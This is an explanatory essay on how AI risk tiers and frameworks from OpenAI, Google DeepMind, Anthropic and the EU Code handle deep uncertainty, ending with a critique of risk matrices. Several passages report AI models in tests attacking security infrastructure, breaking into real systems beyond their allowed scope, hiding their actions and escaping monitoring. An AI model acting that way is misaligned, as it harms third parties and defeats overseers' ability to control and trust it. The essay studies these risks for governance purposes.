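# How risk tiers for advanced AI can express deep uncertainty

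## Risk tiers and the uncertainty that probabilities miss

A risk tier is a category that a developer or regulator defines in advance to set which safeguards or decisions apply to any artificial intelligence (AI) model in it. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models use tiers to decide whether to release a model, who may use it, how closely to monitor it and, in the highest tiers, under what conditions they may continue training it. The first such schemes appeared in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. More than a dozen companies have since published one. The schemes mainly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act against their developers' intentions.

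To put a model in a tier, somebody has to judge how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. For the gravest harms, there is almost no history to learn from. A nuclear engineer can start from past rates of component failure, but nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted pandemics. The tier looks equally definite whether the judgement behind it was easy or close to a guess.

### One placement, step by step

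OpenAI's handling of the cyberattack abilities of Astra, a model it released in September 2026, shows how a model is placed in a risk tier. The process starts with a threat model, an account of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes analysts working back from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, to the help AI might give, and forward from what a model can do to the ways people might misuse it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two pathways to harm. Attackers could use the model to break into well-defended systems, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

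The developer then has to make the threat model testable by setting a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a stated goal.

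Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model turns known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser engine. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that no one had reported. In separate sessions run by experts, it built one attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of an operating system.

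On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability. That was enough for it to pause internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards.

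Astra's safeguards included encryption of the stored model, monitoring of its reasoning and actions, and training to refuse harmful requests. In the company's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the model was rated Critical and that its strongest cyber features were open only to a small group of testers.

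This is a good deal of evidence, but none of it is a probability of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scored companies' schemes against fixed criteria, gave OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance in fully quantitative terms. The framework gives a rough size for severe harm, thousands of people dead or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but no likelihood.

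### Capability, estimated risk and scenario

Risk tiers can be defined by harm as well as by capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state limits directly in terms of harm, usually as a probability of harm of a given severity. Its example is a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Other industries also use risk thresholds, and each threshold divides risks into a tier above it and a tier below it. American aviation rules hold that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators use two thresholds to create three tiers, treating a yearly risk of death to a member of the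 public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Capability is only a proxy for risk. If a model can help make a weapon, whether that leads to deaths also depends on how many people want one, how skilled they are, whether they can get access to the model and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies set capability thresholds mostly by asking whether large-scale harm is possible, with little attention to how likely it is. This can make the thresholds stricter than the risk warrants.

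A third option is to define tiers by scenario. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) ranks this option second of three. It is a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which had gathered experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss a common standard. The memo recommends that developers estimate likelihood and severity in numbers where the risk allows it. A 1% chance of serious harm might then count as acceptable and a 5% chance as unacceptable. Where developers can't estimate these numbers, they should write a core set of harmful scenarios, and assign the top tier when a scenario comes fully true and lower tiers when it comes partly true. They should use capability tiers for risks where scenarios don't work either.

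The memo gives practical reasons for doubting capability tests. The tests can miss dangers in a model with uneven abilities, and they set only a lower bound on what it can do, since a cleverer user may get more out of it. Caputo and colleagues expect numbers to work best in cybersecurity, where defenders already record incidents and small AI-assisted attacks should show up before large ones. They are less hopeful about using numbers for loss of human control over AI, because possible outcomes vary so widely in severity.

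Koessler and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice for now. They argue that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. There have been few incidents, developers understand their own systems poorly, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know the models, and governments, which know the attackers. Practice so far has followed this advice. Even in cybersecurity, which the Oxford memo treats as the most promising domain for numerical estimates, OpenAI chose Astra's risk tier based on its capabilities.

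The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Koessler and colleagues still want risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace the steps from a model's abilities to harm, then find the level of ability at which the risk exceeds that limit. This is sensible, but it makes the uncertainty harder to see, because an evaluator may be able to measure quite well whether a model has crossed a threshold even though the threshold itself was set using the same weak estimates as before.

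### Chance, missing knowledge and deep uncertainty

Risk tiers can easily express chance variation, where the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati give the example of a fair die in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*. Nobody knows which face will come up, but each has a known one-in-six chance. The behavior of AI models also varies by chance. OpenAI tested whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs. No one could have predicted what it would do in a particular run, but the frequency is an adequate measure of its behavior on that test.

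If a die may be loaded, the chances themselves are unknown, but more rolls will reveal them. Astra made no attempts in the same test. With enough time and money, an evaluator could do more runs to learn how close to zero its true rate is. A true failure rate above roughly 3/*n* would produce at least one failure in *n* independent runs more than 95% of the time. So 300 runs without a failure are good evidence that the rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 are good evidence that it is below about 0.1%.

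The calculation holds only if later use resembles the test. OpenAI expanded its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to state that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Repeating the same test provides little evidence about how a model will behave in settings the test does not reproduce, and there is no agreed theory for inferring that behavior from the test results.

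Economists met this difficulty long before AI. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Forty years later, Daniel Ellsberg showed that people treat the two differently. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if the probability of black is below one third, and the second only if it is above one third, so no single probability fits both. These people care about how well they know the odds as well as the odds themselves.

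Deep uncertainty exists when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the full list of outcomes. The idea developed in work on long-term policy, including *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003). *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) applies it to cases where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, the probabilities in their models of it, or the values by which to rank their choices. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* lists the same three items. Values also matter to AI tiers, because setting a tier requires a view of which harms count as severe. But an incomplete list of outcomes is arguably a harder problem for AI, because people can at least debate their values openly.

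Lempert and colleagues criticise an approach they call predict-then-act, in which experts first agree on probabilities and officials then pick the policy that looks best given those probabilities. A tier set by estimated risk works the same way. They argue that this approach leads to "misplaced concreteness", the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's phrase for treating an abstraction as a fact. A probability distribution that summarises assumptions comes to look like a finding about the future. They also report the opposing argument, that officials who get no numbers from experts will make up their own on political grounds. This is a fair worry, and their alternative still uses probabilities. They would start from the available policies, ask in which futures each one fails, and use a few probabilities to describe the risks that remain.

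### Two assumptions that fail

The usual Bayesian way to estimate a risk is to combine data and expert judgement into a probability. This depends on two assumptions that deep uncertainty undermines. The first, precision, is that a single probability, or one clearly specified distribution, can represent what the experts know. The second is that the analyst knows all the possible outcomes beforehand.

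A danger can be easy to describe but hard to assign a probability to. As Zanotti and colleagues point out, anyone who knows that a model can write code can foresee that somebody will trick it into writing malware. The probability of this is much less clear before the model is in wide use. Probabilities are even harder to assign for biological weapons. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a RAND exercise in which teams of researchers, playing hostile groups, planned a biological attack, some of them with a language model's help. The model made little appreciable difference to the plans. But the exercise could not establish whether the same teams would later have come up with a deadlier weapon or found other harmful uses for the model.

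A risk estimate can remain very uncertain even when the problem is split into parts. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors judge the separate steps towards a biological attack: the idea, the acquisition of material, its multiplication, its formulation and its release. This makes it harder for a company to steer the overall estimate, but the estimate may still be imprecise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assessors can say only that the chance of success at each step, given success so far, is between 10% and 50%. The chance of completing all five steps is then between 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and 0.5⁵, or one in 32, a difference of more than 3,000 times. A risk threshold of one in 1,000 falls within this range, so the same evidence would support placing the risk above or below the threshold.

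The assumption about outcomes also fails when nobody has thought of some of them. Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with medicines. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how to treat it, and needs to find out only how often the drug causes it. With AI, they argue, many of the harms that matter have not happened yet, and nobody has thought of them. This goes beyond Knight's problem, in which the events are known and only their probabilities are missing. An analyst cannot give a probability to an event that nobody has described, and cannot treat the listed dangers as the whole risk, because the unlisted ones add an unknown amount to it.

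OpenAI's own testing provided an example earlier in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI, AI agents taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well agents can attack software, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a third-party platform for sharing AI models. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it was then using for its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the company had the protection but had not applied it to the evaluation. Someone had probably imagined an AI system escaping its test environment before, but a risk-tier placement depends on whether the people making it considered that possibility.

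The list of imagined dangers can grow with effort. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that have been imagined but have not happened, and those that have happened. They propose that teams keep writing detailed scenarios for insurance underwriters to price, and accept that this would shrink the unimagined group without emptying it. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. One official exercise asks them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. AI companies could do more to identify even the dangers that people can imagine. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their systems.

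### A doubtful judgement and a yes-or-no trigger

A scientific assessment can report that a finding is uncertain, but a risk tier has to lead to an action, and the safeguards it controls either apply or do not. Some of the uncertainty is lost at each step towards that action. An evaluation gives a score on a scale. Under OpenAI's framework, the company compares this score with an "indicative threshold", a level of performance which suggests that a model *may* have reached the capability in question. The company then weighs the result with other evidence and reduces it all to a single label, such as High.

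The same tier label can reflect quite different states of knowledge. In 2025 OpenAI put a version of GPT-5 in the High tier for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how it defines High in that domain. It chose the higher tier as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Astra's Critical label, by contrast, followed working attacks on hardened software. Someone who saw only the two labels would assume that both models had crossed their thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts three models below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, but an outsider cannot tell from that placement alone whether they fell far short of it or only just.

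A good reason to keep the trigger simple is that a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to decide, once it has a finished product, that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues make this argument for risk thresholds, and it seems to apply equally to capability thresholds. They also recognize that when a launch depends on an estimate, the company benefits from a low one, and uncertainty gives it room to produce one. Deeper uncertainty gives it more room. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers to keep borderline models from being placed in a lower tier. These buffers can change a model's tier, but they don't add information to its label.

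Placing a model in a tier therefore involves judging both how large the risk is and how well it is understood. Either judgement can change without the other. OpenAI had strong evidence that Astra could break into a hardened browser, but much weaker evidence about how much damage attackers would do with such a model. With GPT-5, it was unsure even whether the model had the relevant ability. A large, well-understood risk calls for safeguards, while a poorly understood one also calls for further investigation, and perhaps for temporary safeguards in the meantime. A company that investigates may end up with the same estimate as before but far less doubt about it. The model would then stay in the same tier, and nobody outside the company would see that the uncertainty had fallen.

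## How AI frameworks state uncertainty now

Developers write down some of their doubts about a model, but rarely on the tier label itself. What they have to write, and who can read it, depends on the rules they follow. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out such rules, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drew up its chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also have their own frameworks. Anthropic's is the most instructive because in August 2026 the company raised a published risk rating and gave uncertainty as a reason.

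### A free choice of format under the EU Code

Under Measure 3.4 of the Code, developers must "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers that the most capable models pose. They may give the estimate as "a risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate formats", using numbers, words or both. A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a risk level to each combination of likelihood and severity categories. The Code's examples are a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry that pairs an unlikely event with a high impact, and one that pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

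None of these examples is a probability distribution, and a single word is enough to meet the requirement. A developer who writes "moderate" does not have to add a range or grade the evidence. This latitude has some justification, because developers who always had to give a probability would sometimes invent one. But a regulator cannot tell from the estimate alone whether "moderate" is based on months of testing or on a guess.

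Developers use these estimates and other evidence to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, they must define risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities", and may add the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other metrics. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. A tier's definition can therefore include a probability of harm but doesn't have to. The measurability requirement favours whatever a test can score, and a company could meet it with a threshold that is easy to measure but only loosely connected to harm.

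Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margin, which must allow for uncertainties in the assessment. The signatory must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which helps the regulator know what to watch for. Measure 7.3 also requires the risk estimates, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

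These two measures use the word "uncertainties" only once, in requiring signatories to explain "uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used" and built into other systems. They do not as explicitly require signatories to explain uncertainty about what the model can do or about the risk estimate. The AI Office could perhaps infer such a duty from a broader clause covering any information relevant to understanding the results. Measure 1.1 requires a clearer account of uncertainty about future tiers than these measures require about the present one. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They may use time ranges or probability distributions, and must state the assumptions and uncertainties behind them.

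The public may never see most of this detail, because the Model Report goes to the AI Office, which handles it under the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

### Doubt near the threshold at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group resolves doubt mainly at the point of decision, by weighing test scores against other evidence. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI asks staff who write the safeguards report to assess the remaining risk of severe harm and to note limitations in their information, but gives them no graded scale for doing so. When doubt determined the outcome, as with GPT-5 and at first with Astra, OpenAI said in one sentence that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

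Google DeepMind puts a warning stage below its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, evaluators run early warning tests with an "alert threshold" meant to flag a model before it reaches one of these levels. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the Critical Capability Level. Readers could see from this that the model was getting close, which a plain "not reached" would have hidden, but not how sure the evaluators were that it was still below the level.

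### Anthropic's move to a "strong argument"

Anthropic's earlier policies used AI Safety Levels, each with a specific list of controls. In October 2024 the company loosened the scheme. It stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still uses the old levels to describe existing safeguards, but Anthropic considers a list of controls "overly rigid" for future capabilities.

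The policy instead sets out, for each capability threshold, what a developer should be able to argue. When models are widely relied on, have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage, the developer should make "a strong argument" that the models will not do so in a way that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The argument can begin by simply showing that the models are not capable enough. As that becomes harder to show, Anthropic expects developers to add evidence about monitoring, access restrictions and the models' tendencies. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone.

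Relying on an argument suits deep uncertainty better than a fixed list of tests does, since nobody has to pretend to know years ahead which test will matter. But the outcome then depends on who judges the argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers' views of good risk assessment "may be very different" from one another, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

Anthropic does commit to a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, it must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and discuss whether the relevant threshold has been crossed. It must also say whether the benefits justify the risks. Unlike OpenAI's High and Critical, the resulting ratings, such as "low", describe risk with safeguards in place rather than capability, and they do not require any particular safeguard. The policy does not define a scale for these ratings or require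 Anthropic to state its confidence in them.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the new policy, centred on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated two risks "very low but not negligible": sabotage by its models, and people using its models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For automated research and development (R&D), the danger that AI makes technical progress too fast for society to handle, the rating was "very low". For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

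*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had already used the first of these ratings, finding a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the models of summer 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic used an in-between rating that began "Very low, but higher", after seeing a model take misaligned actions (ones contrary to its developers' intentions) to finish difficult tasks. Earlier versions of the model had in rare cases actively hidden what they were doing.

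Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), published on the 14th, covered the company's models up to 15 July. It rated the risk from "misalignment in high-stakes settings", the successor to the sabotage category, as "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives a second reason in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He says Anthropic held that its main claims supported "very low", but out of caution rated the risk as "only low due to increased uncertainty".

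The evidence had changed since February. Anthropic was now heavily using Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2 internally, both more capable than Opus 4.6. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported problems in its tests of Mythos 5, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and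 organisations.

The July incidents are fairly weak evidence of dangerous goals, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a real website without wishing to do harm. They are stronger evidence about oversight. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's safety case relies partly on monitoring to catch misbehaviour, yet Anthropic did not notice the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective search. This news may not change an estimate of how often models misbehave, but it should reduce trust in that estimate.

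The central argument changed less. Anthropic still thought its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as the ability to reason towards a harmful act without leaving signs of it. It also still thought it would probably have found any serious misalignment that appeared across many situations.

The August report also attempts something more formal. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. As Mowshowitz relays it, each part is then a product:

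risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

The total is the sum over the three parts. The arithmetic is sound, but Anthropic states the terms in words, not numbers. It calls undetected severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and says its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from it. Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 70%. The chance that such misalignment exists and goes unmitigated is then 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Another reader could just as correctly take them to mean 5% and 55%, which gives 0.05 × 0.45, or about 2.3%, more than seven times as much.

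Neither the policy nor February's summary table settles which reader is right. The August definitions that Mowshowitz discusses distinguish kinds of misalignment, such as known and unknown, but do not define degrees of likelihood. In February Anthropic did quantify severity, giving a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the "very large increase" that concerned it. Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, this example puts a number on the size of the danger but not on its probability.

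How the claims support one another is even harder to express in words. Anthropic offers four lines of evidence against undetected pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and direct assessment of the results. Individually, these make such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they are supposed to make it "very unlikely". That follows if the lines of evidence tend to fail for different reasons. If each had a 30% chance of missing the problem, again an invented figure, and the failures were independent, all four would miss it about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). If one common cause could defeat them all, the figure could be as high as 30%. The models' ability to recognise when they are being tested might be such a cause. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and, according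 to Mowshowitz, acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities.

Mowshowitz thinks "low" is the right rating, given how much could be wrong with the argument. But he rejects the claim that safeguards would probably limit the harm from pervasive misalignment, because such misalignment would by definition already have escaped detection. He also notes that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". If that risk belongs in the total, the total could not have been "very low", even without the added caution.

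The two ratings are also hard to compare because the category's definition changed. In February it included harm from "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. Mowshowitz reports that the August version excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Anthropic therefore gave a higher rating to what seems to be a narrower danger, so a reader who compared only the ratings would probably underestimate the change.

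The new rating does not seem to have changed what Anthropic did. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release.

### Less confidence about automated R&D

Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D has two alternative tests. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, AI normally gains a factor of nine in effective scale in a year, so doubled progress would mean a factor of 81. Anthropic revised the wording in July 2026 and admitted that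 the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the rating for this threat "stays at 'low'" but with noticeably less conviction. February's table rated the threat "very low", however, so August's "low" would be an increase. The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic rated three of the four threats "very low" in that table, then summarized the risks from all four as "low" directly below it. Anthropic used "low" both as a specific rating and as a general term for everything near the bottom of the scale.

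Axios quotes Anthropic as being "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports" because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. Once successive models all score near the maximum, a test cannot show whether the latest one is slightly better or far better. Anthropic had already said in February that it hoped to develop new methods as the existing ones reached their limits.

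The remaining measures do not agree well. Mowshowitz reports that on a test of whether models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, a large gain. On a general index of capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which he equates to about a month of progress. A single rating does not show readers this disagreement.

The same commentary mentions another revision in August. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and gave a worse rating to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The earlier rating had been too favourable because the company did not know about the gap. No statement of confidence would have identified it, but a rating with stated reasons would at least have shown how much depended on the filters.

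### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the February section on automated R&D with the help of unpublished material. After summarising Anthropic's case that the risk was very low, METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This objection does not mean that the risk was higher, because a report can fail to support a correct conclusion. But a reader who saw only "very low" would not have known that METR found the case for it inadequate.

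METR (2026) published a review and an update to it in May. In the update, METR anticipated changes to Anthropic's report and expected the public version to match them in content, though not necessarily in wording. This is the closest thing to a reply in the public record.

METR then examined the August report with much greater access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also called it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

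The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed on this point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their wording. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If that indicator measures progress as the policy defines it, the example above would give about 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold. Few people would think that difference important, but the public version presented it as a clear "not yet".

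METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of METR's estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of two in Anthropic's policy is well inside this range, although the policy's baseline differs slightly from METR's. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's public report that Anthropic had already met it.

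With the evidence this close, the wording of a rule can decide the result. Anthropic's threshold requires it to "observe or expect" a doubling, and a central estimate just below two does not meet that test. A company that treated a threshold as crossed whenever it could not rule out a crossing, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, would have reached the opposite conclusion from the same figures. The choice of wording also affects whether external review is required. Anthropic's policy automatically requires it when a report covers models that the company concludes have crossed this threshold and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. Otherwise, a review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the reviewers, requests one, and that review may be private. METR's reviews went ahead, although the policy did not guarantee a review in a borderline case.

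Even then, outsiders learned less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential details that could help its competitors move faster, a reasonable concern, especially where faster progress is itself the danger. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it.

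The August misalignment rating received a lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### Reading a single rating

A reader can infer from a rating of "low" that the company considers the risk small after safeguards. If the company previously rated the same danger "very low", the reader can also infer that it has become more worried. This comparison is valid only if the category has stayed the same, and the misalignment category apparently has not.

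Readers can't tell from the word "low" alone whether Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk or became less sure of it. Anthropic has handled uncertainty in two ways. In February it kept the rating for new kinds of weapons at "low" and stated the "substantial uncertainty" beside it. In August it let uncertainty raise the misalignment rating itself to "low". The two ratings can't be compared directly, because the second includes an allowance for uncertainty that readers can't subtract.

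Raising a risk rating because of uncertainty doesn't necessarily confuse the two, since greater uncertainty can raise the estimated risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 0.05% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 2% if it has a serious flaw. If the company is certain that the argument is sound, its overall estimate is 0.05%. If the incidents of July lead it to allow a 10% chance of a flaw, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 0.25%. That is five times higher, only because the company trusts the argument less. Anthropic might instead have left its estimate unchanged and moved up a level as a precaution. The phrase "increased uncertainty" could describe either case.

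Later findings can suggest that a risk is higher or lower than first thought. In August Anthropic realised that its first search had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth break-in, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The fourth incident was a reason to trust the original check less, but the wider search was a reason to worry less about undiscovered incidents of the same kind. Under the policy's timetable, the next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. If it rates the risk "low" again, that could mean that neither finding changed the assessment much, or that both did and their effects cancelled out.

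## Risk matrices and what they hide

A rating such as "low" combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A risk matrix, one of the formats the EU Code accepts, separates the two, so the cell a developer chooses shows whether it thinks the harm is unlikely or merely minor. But the colours and scores that people read off the grid are less reliable than they look, and the grid doesn't show how uncertain the developer is about likelihood or severity.

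### Building and reading a matrix

*Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an article in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, describes the usual procedure in the oil industry. A company first chooses the size of the grid, most often five rows by five columns, and the number of colours. It then lists what could go wrong, estimates the probability and cost of each outcome, and puts the outcome in the matching cell. Green means the risk is acceptable, yellow means the company should monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red means the company must act. The colours therefore work as risk tiers. Many companies also number the probability and cost categories and multiply each outcome's two numbers to get a score, which they use to decide which risks to address first.

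No scientific method exists for setting the boundaries between categories, so many practitioners take them from their company's manuals. The top category often has no upper limit. JPT describes a matrix that puts every loss above $20 million in the same category, including one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout.

### Cox's three conditions

The risk analyst Tony Cox published the best-known critique, "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?", in 2008. He defined risk as probability multiplied by severity, and asked when a matrix's colours would agree with that number. The blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) works through his argument with both scales running from 0 to 1, and explains the three conditions he set.

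Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green one. The points where probability times severity equals a fixed value, such as 0.2, form a curve that slopes downwards, because a higher severity needs a lower probability to give the same product. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical. If a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, one of these curves would cross it, leaving part of the green cell above the curve and part of the red cell below. Some green risks would then be larger than some red ones. Red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge, so the matrix needs at least three colours.

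Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the bottom row. Probabilities in that row go down to zero, so even its most severe cell contains risks close to zero, which are smaller than many risks in the green cell at the bottom left. The same reasoning rules out red cells in the left column, where severity goes down to zero.

Cox's next condition, betweenness, is that a risk should not jump from green to red without passing through a colour in between if its probability and severity both rise gradually. A two-by-two grid always fails this condition, because a line through its centre goes straight from the bottom-left cell to the top-right one.

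The last condition, consistent colouring, requires equal risks to have equal colours. No grid can fully achieve this, because the curves of equal risk cut across the cells. Cox therefore applied the condition only to red and green and assigned the mixed cases to the intermediate colour.

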